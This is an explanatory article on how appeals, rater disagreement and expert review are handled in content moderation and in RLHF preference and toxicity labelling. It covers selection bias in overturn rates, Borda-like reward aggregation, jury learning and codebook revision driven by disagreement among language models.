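Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases in which it saw the content. The figure rises to 88% if default decisions, made when a platform doesn't provide the content, count as victories for the user. A default doesn't show whether the original decision was wrong, because the platform may have been hiding a mistake, lost the file, or decided that answering wasn't worth the trouble. Appeals Centre Europe's earlier *Transparency Report* (2025) said that more than three quarters of over 1,500 decisions had gone against the platform, a figure that probably included defaults.

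Leaving out defaults doesn't solve the larger problem, which is that the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose the reviewer who hears the appeals is always right. Then

overturn rate = (e × w) ÷ (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

Here e is the share of all decisions that are wrong, w is the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and r is the share of correctly treated users who appeal. If 5% of removals are wrong, and 20% of wrongly treated users appeal but only 2% of correctly treated users do, the overturn rate is 34%. If both groups are equally likely to appeal, the overturn rate is 5%, even though the moderators have made the same number of mistakes.

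Facebook's figures for the EU show how much this can matter. This table covers removals of unpaid content in the first half of 2025:

| Rule | Automated share of removals | Complaints per 100 removals | Share of complaints that succeeded | Restored after complaint, per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 2.6 | 94% | 2.5 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21.4 | 12% | 2.5 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23.0 | 17% | 4.0 |
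| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 13.7 | 55% | 7.6 |
| Spam | 99% | 3.6 | 27% | 1.0 |
| All rules | 81% | 9.5 | 35% | 3.3 |

Complaints reversed about 2.5% of Facebook's removals under both its cybersecurity and hateful conduct rules. The overturn rate, the share of complaints that succeed, was eight times as high for cybersecurity because people whose posts were removed as hateful were much more likely to complain, and they usually lost. These ratios are approximate because some complaints concerned removals from before January 2025.

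The last column isn't an error rate either, because many people with good grounds for a complaint never make one. Meta's precision of 91% implies that roughly 9% of its enforcement actions on Facebook are wrong. If that figure also applied to these removals, complaints corrected at most a little over a third of the mistakes. The comparison is crude because the precision figure is global and a year newer, but it suggests that most wrongful removals stand.

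A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. Meta also restores content when circumstances change, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. In its DSA report, Meta writes of automated removals that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

Companies can also make mistakes look rare by reporting them as a share of all content rather than of removals. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Most posts break no rule and never come up for removal, so this figure would be tiny even if a large share of Meta's removals were wrong.

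Organised complaints also distort the dispute bodies' figures. After a Champions League football match, one organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram, many of them comparing Black players to monkeys. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with Meta in all 20 of these disputes that it had reviewed. Meta had failed to enforce a clear rule each time, but a single gap in enforcement could have caused most of these failures. The three civil society groups, which were looking for such gaps, submitted nearly half of the cases the Centre reviewed about content left online.

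### What an appeal can catch

Selection bias makes appeals a poor measure of accuracy, but it also makes them effective at triggering further review. A wrongly treated user has a motive to object and may know things that no reviewer does, such as what a local joke means or who is in a photograph.

| Trigger | What starts the review | Can it catch an error that all reviewers made? | What it tends to miss |
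|---|---|---|---|
| Split vote | Reviewers disagree | No | Posts that fewer than two reviewers have judged |
| Cross-check | A wrongful removal looks likely or costly | Yes | Harmful posts that nobody flagged |
| Appeal | An affected person objects | Yes | Mistakes that nobody notices or contests |

Shared errors are a particular danger in automated moderation. If someone wrongly adds a harmless picture to the list of banned images, the matching software removes every copy without any reviewer having a chance to disagree. In late 2025, a software bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives. Problems like these can affect thousands of users at once, and a complaint from any one of them is enough to prompt another look.

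Appeals work less well for harmful posts that stay up. Their authors have no reason to appeal, the people attacked may never see them, and users who do see them gain little from a long dispute. Organisations can help by disputing such posts themselves. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma people, migrants and others. Most had slipped past automated filters or had never been assessed, and a vote among reviewers could not have found the unassessed ones. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed.

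An appeal gets a decision reviewed again, but the second review may not correct a mistake. A reviewer who relies on the same badly worded rule will probably repeat the error. A reviewer with different information or a different standard has a better chance of catching it, which is one argument for using outside bodies. Users can also file baseless complaints to waste reviewers' time, and the DSA lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who do this often.

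### Whether the corrections spread

Correcting the decision on one post helps one user, but to prevent the same mistake from happening again, the company has to change the software, the reviewers' training or the rule.

Meta uses appeals to detect problems in its moderation software. According to its DSA report, it monitors how many people appeal each automated system's decisions and how many of them win. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may investigate. For matching software, they check whether the suspect entry on the banned list breaks the rules. For a classifier, they send a sample of its recent decisions to human reviewers, or retire it if it has clearly broken.

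This signal misses more errors where few people appeal. In the same period, users or Meta itself reversed 23.1% of automated removals of Italian content on Facebook but only 5.9% of those in Slovenian. The software may make fewer mistakes in Slovenian, or Slovenian speakers may appeal less. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by its software and reviewers, whether or not anyone has complained.

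Meta trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so a wrong decision can teach a classifier to repeat the mistake. The obvious remedy is to replace the original label whenever an appeal succeeds. Meta doesn't explain in its DSA report whether it does this, or whether rulings by the Oversight Board and the dispute bodies ever reach the training data, and there appears to be no public evidence either way. Even if Meta did correct the labels, the corrections would come only from contested cases, so the classifiers would learn most about the mistakes that provoke complaints.

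The evidence that cases affect policy is better. Oversight Board recommendations led Meta to label AI-generated content. According to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the Board's guidance also led Meta to send more specific notices to users whose posts it removes after a government report. The dispute bodies can affect policy less directly. Appeals Centre Europe sent the European Commission examples from the three civil society groups for a report on systemic risks, which could put pressure on platforms to fix the recurring problems. OpenAI has tried a faster method, using disagreements between GPT-4 and its policy experts to find unclear wording in a moderation policy.

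## Preference and toxicity labels, where there may be no right answer

Preference labels record which of two chatbot answers a rater thinks is better, and developers use them to shape how chatbots behave. Raters may have little guidance on what counts as better, whereas moderators can check a post against a written rule. When raters disagree, no later test can show who was right. Labels for toxic or hateful language raise the same problem, because people can read the same words and disagree about how much offence is too much.

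### From votes to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters read a prompt and two answers and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They adjust the scores until the gap between two answers predicts how often raters choose each one:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Engineers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

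Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A. Training looks for the gap d with the smallest loss:

loss = −0.6 × ln σ(d) − 0.4 × ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is smallest where σ(d) = 0.6. That gives d = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

The calculation uses only the vote share, so two very different groups of 100 raters could produce the same gap of 0.41. In the first, every rater is nearly indifferent and chooses A six times out of ten. In the second, 60 raters love A and hate B, and 40 feel the opposite. The gap is the same because a single score can only fit the average of the raters' choice probabilities, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows for raters whose judgement varies with stress. Either answer would be fine for the first group, but any answer will annoy at least 40 people in the second.

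Taking a majority vote before training makes this worse. The label becomes "A wins", and the loss then keeps falling as the gap grows past 0.41.

The last stage of training can also magnify a small gap. Engineers usually penalise the language model for drifting from its earlier version, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap ÷ β). If the earlier version gave both answers equally often, the trained model gives A 60% of the time when β = 1, matching the raters. When β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model almost never gives the minority's answer.

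### Pooling raters who want different things

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when a reward model's data omits "hidden context" that affects raters' choices, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed, the model ranks answers by a version of the Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others.

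For example, suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, even though 60% of raters rank A first. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head to head. B could be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But without answer C, A would have won, so the result depends on which other answers happened to be in the data.

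The rule also rewards dishonesty. If A's supporters pretend to like B least, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units, mentioning it provides an average benefit of 3.2 units per user, but a majority vote would reject it.

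The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison doesn't record how much the rater cares. They also found that pooling works well when the hidden differences amount to the same kind of random noise for every answer, because the reward model then ranks answers by their average value. Pooling therefore handles disagreement caused by carelessness much better than disagreement between opposing camps. The Borda result assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, so it only approximates what happens with real data.

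### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets of chatbot answers to find out which kind of disagreement is more common. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters per pair. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where they had only slight preferences.

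The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
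| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and no expert can say which length is correct. An expert could help with mistakes, which raters may overlook or judge more or less harshly, but mistakes were a factor in at most a quarter of the disputes. When a request has two meanings, the chatbot could ask which one the user meant.

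Standard reward models mostly failed to reflect these disputes in their scores. One model, trained on raters' pooled HelpSteer2 scores, put the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most called it a tie. When some raters strongly preferred one answer and some the other, the average gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for a tie.

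Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's didn't solve the problem, although the arithmetic of the 60–40 split suggests it should produce smaller gaps. A likely reason is that a reward model learns general patterns, such as a preference for longer answers, and applies them to new pairs whether or not people would agree about those pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured how well models could tell strongly disputed pairs from agreed ones. Bradley–Terry models, which use the σ formula, had an AUC of 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers' own models, which predict a range of scores for each answer, picked the preferred answer about as well as the Bradley–Terry models did. Their AUC for detecting disputed pairs was higher, at 0.58 to 0.65, but that is still a weak basis for deciding which pairs to send to review.

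AI judges also failed to reflect disagreement among annotators. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to compare the MultiPref answers, it named a winner for 74% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on.

### Votes without opinions behind them

Some of the votes in a split may also be unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for raters who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations, they found 683 cases in which someone had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice on a 100-point scale. In 20% of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100.

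The team classified 44 of these large changes, all involving identical answers. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 and had made one up on the spot in 14. Only one looked like a genuine preference that hadn't settled. These were the team's own judgements about cases chosen for their inconsistency, so they don't show how many preference labels overall have no real preference behind them.

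In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of harmful prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. But consistent raters aren't necessarily better, since someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. The study didn't test whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

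This is another reason to give some raters the same example twice, as Harvey and colleagues advise. A panel can't resolve a disagreement if one side has no view on the example.

Other splits come from forcing people to choose between answers they would accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 Malaysians judged answers separately, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 prompts. On the question of when Malaysia became independent, for instance, they could accept both 1957, when Malaya did, and 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. For 79% of prompts, at least two of the answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that most people accepted.

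The 79% is close to what random acceptance would produce, so it doesn't establish that there are several valid cultural viewpoints, although Chua and colleagues see it as evidence of them. Participants accepted 65% of the answers. If they had done so at random, each answer would have had a 72% chance of winning at least two votes out of three, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of differing viewpoints. The numbers do show that many answers were good enough. Letting raters mark both answers as acceptable saves reviewers from settling disputes that don't matter.

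### What developers disclose

When annotators disagree about a comparison, developers can drop it, average its labels, collect more labels or escalate it. According to Zhang and colleagues, NVIDIA left examples with high disagreement out of the original public version of HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, later published the individual labels for both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref with help from the datasets' creators.

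Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting as standard in the field, and Ghafouri and colleagues write that developers filter out high-disagreement items or give them less weight. Neither group describes escalation as normal practice. But these are researchers' descriptions, and a company may treat its private data differently from a dataset it publishes.

Dropping disputed comparisons keeps arbitrary labels out of training, but it also removes the evidence that people disagree. The reward model will still have to score answers to similar prompts, and it will do so using patterns from cases where people agreed.

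### Sending some comparisons to people

AI models now supply many preference labels because they are cheaper than people, so asking a person for a label is itself a form of escalation. *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues, introduced a method that learns which comparisons to send to people and which to leave to an AI model.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, developed the idea for users with different tastes. A small language model reads a description of a person and estimates the probability p that they would prefer the first of two answers. Three other models make the same estimate, and the researchers take their average, q, as a stand-in for the truth. The expected error of the small model's label is then

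q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

| Small model (p) | Average of the other models (q) | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

The method sends comparisons with a high expected error to a person first. It therefore prioritises a comparison where one model's confident estimate conflicts with the other models' estimates over one where every model has low confidence. It can also give priority to people whose tastes the models predict badly, or to a group the developer wants to serve especially well.

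In the main test, 20% of comparisons received the person's true label and the small model labelled the rest. Language models trained on this mixture achieved 75–86% of the improvement they would have gained from true labels on every comparison. An established method for choosing which comparisons get true labels achieved 50–59%, and choosing those where the small model was least certain achieved 40–49%. In absolute terms, though, the new method improved the average accuracy score by only 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 100 over the established method.

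The experiment used fictional profiles whose synthetic preferences were already in the dataset, so no people answered questions while it ran. In a small follow-up, 13 human raters ranked answers from four of the trained models. On average, they ranked the model with 20% true labels level with the fully labelled one, but they put the fully labelled one first more often (38% of the time, compared with 27%).

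Like a split vote, this trigger can miss shared errors, in this case when all four models are wrong about a person in the same way.

Choosing comparisons carefully may matter less when AI labels are plentiful. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) tested a selection method designed for AI judges with known biases. For any fixed number of human labels, the method's relative advantage shrank as the number of AI labels grew.

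### Whose ruling?

Asking people what they prefer is different from asking an expert to decide what others should prefer. A retina specialist may overrule two colleagues because she saw a haemorrhage they missed, but an expert who overrules a crowd about a joke may just have a different sense of humour.

In the 60–40 split, sending the label to an expert can cost more than following the majority and satisfy fewer people. If the label follows the majority, 60% of people agree with it. Suppose an expert decides instead, and on this question the expert's values are no more representative than those of a person picked at random. The expert then has a 60% chance of siding with the majority and a 40% chance of siding with the minority, so on average 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52% of people will agree with the ruling.

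Developers also choose which experts review the labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites research in which feminist and anti-racist activists labelled hate speech systematically differently from crowd workers. It also cites research in which people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets labelled them differently from graduate students. Both the activists and the graduate students could claim to be experts, so whoever appoints the reviewer may largely decide the label.

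Expertise still matters in these disputes, since members of the group that a comment targets may understand it better than other raters do. A named reviewer who gives reasons is also easier to challenge than a formula. But these points support consulting the people affected and publishing the reasoning, which requires more than sending every split vote to a senior colleague.

Worries about pay can hide disagreement among raters before any review begins. *The Consensus Trap*, a review by Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) of 346 papers, argues that workers in insecure jobs give the answers they think the client wants, to avoid losing money. A unanimous label may then reflect little more than the raters' guesses about what the client wants.

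### Keeping every rater's label

The main alternative to both averaging and escalation is to keep the disagreement in the data and train a model to reproduce it. The simplest version uses vote shares (soft labels), so a two-to-one vote becomes 67% and 33%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this with four preference datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes labels only if they contradict the definition of a preference pair, and treats other differences between raters as a range of legitimate scores.

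A vote share doesn't show who disagreed. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict each rater's label separately. The model processes the text in a shared network, then uses a small output layer for each rater. They tested it on 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network, which 18 raters had labelled as hate speech or not. The majority vote across the model's predictions matched the raters' majority vote better than a model trained on majority labels did, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 59.5 compared with 57.3. Training took about two minutes longer. Results were mixed on six tasks about emotions in Reddit posts.

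Keeping the predictions for each rater separate also helps identify posts to escalate. If the model predicts that a share s of raters would call a post hateful, the uncertainty is s × (1 − s), which ranges from 0 when they all agree to 0.25 when they split evenly. On the Gab posts, it averaged 0.17 when the model's majority prediction was wrong and 0.05 when it was right. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest sending uncertain posts to human moderators, though this would miss some errors that came with little uncertainty.

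*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the builder choose whose predicted opinions count. A moderator might ask for a jury of 12 with six women and four Black members. The software picks matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would judge a new comment, and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries that fit the description. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision, which shows how much the outcome depends on the jury's makeup.

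On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary model, which makes one prediction for all raters, was off by 0.90. The improvement was largest for Black raters, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that knew only the raters' demographic groups was off by 0.81, so the system had learned about individuals as well as group stereotypes.

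Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The average jury had 2.9 times as large a share of non-white members as the original pool of raters, and the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. The experiment couldn't settle whether those changes were improvements, because that depends on whose judgement ought to count. The jurors are also only predictions based on people's old labels, so nobody from the community in question reads the comment, and the predictions can't include anything those people would have learned from talking to the other jurors.

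### Posts between offensive and hateful

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) shows the limits of keeping disagreement in the data. The test used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled as normal, offensive or hateful by three crowd workers. The workers disagreed on about half of the posts. For 43% of the contested posts in the test set, they disagreed only on whether the post was offensive or hateful.

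The researchers trained three versions of BERT, an older language model. The first learned to predict the majority's label, and the second learned to predict vote shares. The third had a separate output for each of 106 workers and averaged those outputs.

| | Majority label | Vote shares | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on all contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
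| Accuracy on offensive-or-hateful splits | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on those splits | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Neither alternative restored accuracy on the contested posts, and the model with separate outputs did worst. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the labels themselves need to change. They suggest, for example, replacing the line between offensive and hateful with a graded scale of harm, but they didn't test this.

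The accuracy figures depend partly on the choice of reference label, which for a contested post is the majority vote. If opinion in the wider population is evenly divided, the label depends on which three workers happened to see the post, and no model can predict that reliably. A model that correctly learned the minority's view would be scored lower for it. The study shows that these methods don't make contested labels more predictable, but it doesn't show that they fail to represent the people who disagreed.

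The third model may also have had too little training data. Its workers needed only 50 training posts each to qualify, whereas the 18 raters of the Gab posts had labelled about 4,800 each on average. Averaging the outputs also loses the minority views that the separate outputs were supposed to preserve. Jury learning avoids that step, but the researchers couldn't try it because HateXplain has no demographic information about its workers.

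Each worker highlighted the words behind their decision, and these highlights suggest that many of the disputes were genuine. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels for an offensive-or-hateful post, the highlighted words overlapped substantially, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. They had apparently noticed the same thing but judged it differently. With only three workers per post, though, the study couldn't rule out carelessness in any particular case.

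The model with separate outputs was less confident when it was wrong, and the researchers propose using low confidence to send posts to human reviewers. This would work only if the model were more confident when it is right. The 49.5% figure covers only its errors, and averaging 106 differing outputs could lower confidence on every contested post.

### The system still has to act

Predicting that 40% of people will find a comment hateful doesn't settle whether to remove it. Gordon and colleagues make this point against systems that only report how opinions are split. A classifier can't please everyone, they argue, so "we have to make a choice". Keeping the disagreement in the labels postpones that choice until the system is in use. The builder still needs a rule for making the decision, but can see whom the rule overrules and can change it without collecting new labels.

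An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how much the choice of rule matters. They used preference data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that predicted a range of scores did worse, at 32%, when the researchers used its average prediction. When they used the bottom of the range, the rate fell to 13%. With this method, accuracy at recognising helpful answers to ordinary prompts was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from using the predicted range to favour caution when the two goals conflicted.

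A chatbot can give different people different answers on matters of taste. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues simulated 60 raters, split equally between those who liked concise, detailed and technical answers. A single reward model predicted their choices with 46.9% accuracy, worse than chance. Three separate models, each trained on raters with similar choices, reached 67.9%. The simulation made the groups unusually distinct, and a real chatbot would have to work out which group a user belongs to.

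A chatbot can also avoid guessing by asking what the user meant, but automated tests may penalise developers who train it to do so. Zhang and colleagues found six ambiguous prompts in a popular benchmark where one of the chatbots had asked for clarification, and the AI judge marked that reply down in five. They recommend removing such divisive prompts from general tests of ability.

Judging a public comment can't be left to personal taste, because the platform must either leave the comment up or take it down, and that decision affects the people it targets. Someone has to decide how many objections are enough and whether objections from the people targeted should count for more. A panel is more justified in settling these questions once, in a written rule that others can read and dispute, than in ruling on each comment according to its members' own values.

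## Using disagreement to rewrite the guidelines

When a panel settles a contested comment, it corrects only that comment's label. If raters disagreed because the guidelines are unclear, they will keep disagreeing about similar comments until someone clarifies the rule. The retina specialists made their grade definitions more precise while settling disagreements about individual photographs. Other projects review disagreements mainly to improve the rules, because one decision about a rule can settle thousands of later cases.

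### Finding the unclear rule

*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) starts from the problem that complete guidelines for crowd workers are hard to write, even for a simple category. If workers are asked to pick out pictures of cats, some will include cartoon cats and some won't. Whoever collects the labels may mistake this difference for carelessness and reject honest work.

Revolt uses workers' disagreements to find the unclear parts of a category, so builders don't have to write detailed guidelines in advance. It groups similar disputed items, such as cartoons, and the builder then decides how to label each group. This costs more at the start than ordinary labelling, but a builder who later changes the definition can relabel a whole group without paying for new labels.

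OpenAI applied the idea to moderation rules, with a language model in place of the crowd. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes three steps:

1. Policy experts write a rule and use it to label a small set of examples.
2. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguous wording and clarify the rule. They repeat the last two steps until they are satisfied.

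OpenAI wrote that this cut the time needed to revise a policy from months to hours, but it published no test of whether the revised policies produced better labels. Some of the mismatches were probably GPT-4's mistakes. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, the model labelled about as well as lightly trained people and worse than well-trained moderators in every area tested. If experts reword a clear rule until GPT-4 applies it correctly, they may do no harm, but they haven't found a gap in the policy.

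If the experts revise the rule enough times against a small set of examples, it may fit those examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. They would notice only if they had set aside other labelled examples to test the finished rule.

### Six models and a codebook for tutoring

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, did set examples aside. They worked with two education experts who were labelling what maths tutors do in online lessons. The experts' codebook had 29 labels, such as giving a hint or praising a student's effort, and raters could also answer "none". After the first version in January 2026, the experts met weekly for six months to compare their labels, argue until they agreed and revise the codebook. By July they had agreed on labels for another 4,032 utterances, which became the test set.

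The researchers then went back to the January codebook and had six language models, each from a different company, use it to label 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. They chose models from different companies after an earlier trial in which switching models changed the labels more than asking a model to imitate a particular expert did.

To find the disputed utterances, He and colleagues used vote entropy:

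D = −Σ (p × log₂ p) ÷ log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that chose a label, Σ adds up the results for all the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. Dividing by log₂ n puts the score on a scale from 0, when all the models agree, to 1, when they all differ. Suppose three of the six models label an utterance "giving a hint", two choose "prompting a correction" and one chooses "giving the answer". Then

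D = (1/2 × 1 + 1/3 × 1.585 + 1/6 × 2.585) ÷ 2.585 = 0.56

Other splits give these scores:

| How the six models voted | Vote entropy |
|---|---|
| 6–0 | 0 |
| 5–1 | 0.25 |
| 3–3 | 0.39 |
| 4–1–1 | 0.48 |
| 3–2–1 | 0.56 |
| Six different labels | 1 |

The score rises when the vote is closer and when more labels compete. A 4–1–1 split therefore scores higher than a 3–3 split, even though four of the six models agree. This suits a codebook with 30 possible labels, because an utterance that could fall under three of them may expose more than one unclear boundary.

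The researchers also scored each label by averaging the scores of the utterances to which any model had applied it, giving more weight to utterances where more models did so. "Revoicing", in which a tutor rephrases what a student said, was the most disputed label at 0.64, and telling students they are right was the least disputed at 0.19.

### Three ways to ask an expert

The experts could not review everything, so each method covered 12 labels, drawn from the top, middle and bottom of that ranking. The same two experts tried all three methods, and a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the drafting.

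In codebook verifying, GPT-5.6 Sol read the disputed utterances and the six models' reasons, then proposed changes to the codebook. The experts accepted, rejected or edited these changes.

In **question answering**, it turned the disputes into general questions, such as how to tell similar labels apart or what to do when a tutor does two things at once. Each expert answered 36 questions without seeing the utterances behind them, and the model revised the codebook to match their answers.

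In **rationale labelling**, each expert labelled 60 disputed utterances and explained every choice, without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.6 Sol used these 120 decisions to rewrite the entries for the 24 labels the experts chose.

The original six models then labelled the test set with each codebook. The researchers combined the six answers in eight different ways, including majority voting and Dawid–Skene, and averaged the results. The last column gives the F1 score for the ten most disputed labels.

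| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy | F1, most disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| January version | – | 53.4% | 0.295 |
| Revised by AI alone | None | 53.1% | 0.323 |
| Codebook verifying, best version | 53 minutes | 53.7% | 0.346 |
| Question answering, best version | 179 minutes | 60.5% | 0.526 |
| Rationale labelling | 169 minutes | 64.9% | 0.568 |
| Experts' own July version | Six months of meetings | 57.8% | 0.429 |

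AI-only revision failed because the models' disagreements showed which boundaries were unclear but not where the experts wanted them, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to guess. Asking experts to check its guesses helped little. An expert editing a plausible draft can leave a wrong guess in place, but has to make the missing decision when labelling a case from scratch.

Earlier attempts to do without the experts had also failed. On a smaller test, two established methods for automatically improving a model's instructions scored 48.7% and 51.2%, while the unrevised codebook scored 55.0%. The team then tried having two copies of GPT-4o debate 336 utterances that the experts had at first labeled differently, with each copy given one expert's original label. At best, the debates reached the experts' eventual answer 52.1% of the time, which is about as good as random guessing if that answer was always one of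 the two original labels.

Rationale labelling raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, or about 460 more correct labels in the test set, after the experts made 120 decisions about other utterances. If they had spent the same time correcting labels one by one, they could have fixed at most 120. The advantage grows with the size of the collection, since the models can apply the new codebook to any number of transcripts. But about a third of the models' labels still differed from the experts'.

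### What the three hours relied on

The experiment doesn't show that three hours of work can replace six months, because the experts labelled the 120 disputed cases after the six months were over. By then they had argued about thousands of utterances, including every one in the test set, and could pass on what they had learned in their explanations. Each expert estimated that the whole project had taken about 300 hours. Two experts new to the material might have explained their choices less well, or disagreed with each other.

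The July codebook also had some disadvantages in this comparison. People wrote it, while a language model wrote the others, and language models did all the labelling. Nobody tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could have improved the July version by rewording alone. The experts also didn't revisit agreed labels when the codebook changed, so some of the test labels may follow older rules than those in the final version.

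Besides the form of the experts' answers, the three methods differed in when they were done and how many codebook entries could change. Both experts did codebook verifying first, question answering second and rationale labelling last, with a week or two between methods. They gave question answering the highest possible rating for raising distinctions they hadn't considered, so it may have prepared them for the labelling that followed. Allowing the question-answering method to revise 25 entries instead of 12 raised its accuracy from 58.0% to 60.5%.

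He and colleagues acknowledge that one project with two experts may not represent others. The list of labels also stayed largely the same throughout this project, so the method might help less in a field that is still deciding which categories it needs.

### Disputed cases or random ones?

The experiment also can't show that disputed cases were better teaching material than random ones, because no expert worked on a random selection. The researchers did find, on 825 earlier utterances, that three models' majority label was less accurate when the models disagreed more. So disagreement is a sign of a hard case, but a hard case may still be a poor guide to a general rule, for instance if a transcription error made it hard.

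Rationale labelling helped most with the most disputed labels, raising their F1 score by 0.273, compared with 0.067 for the least disputed. The larger gain may not come from choosing disputed cases, because those labels also had the most room for improvement. The experts' own July codebook produced the same pattern, with gains of 0.134 and 0.007, even though the experts hadn't used the models' disagreements to choose what to discuss.

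A direct test would give similar experts equal numbers of disputed and random utterances and have the same model revise the same entries. The disputed utterances would likely help more. The ten least disputed labels cover 53% of the test set, so experts given a random sample would spend much of their time on labels that the models already apply fairly consistently. However, a random sample would include some of the models' shared errors, which a disagreement score can't detect.

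### Stress-testing the rules for chatbots

A comparison with random cases does exist for another kind of guideline, the specifications (sometimes called constitutions) that AI companies write to describe how their models should behave. During training, AI models often judge answers against these documents, so an unclear passage can lead them to reward one kind of answer in one case and the opposite kind in another.

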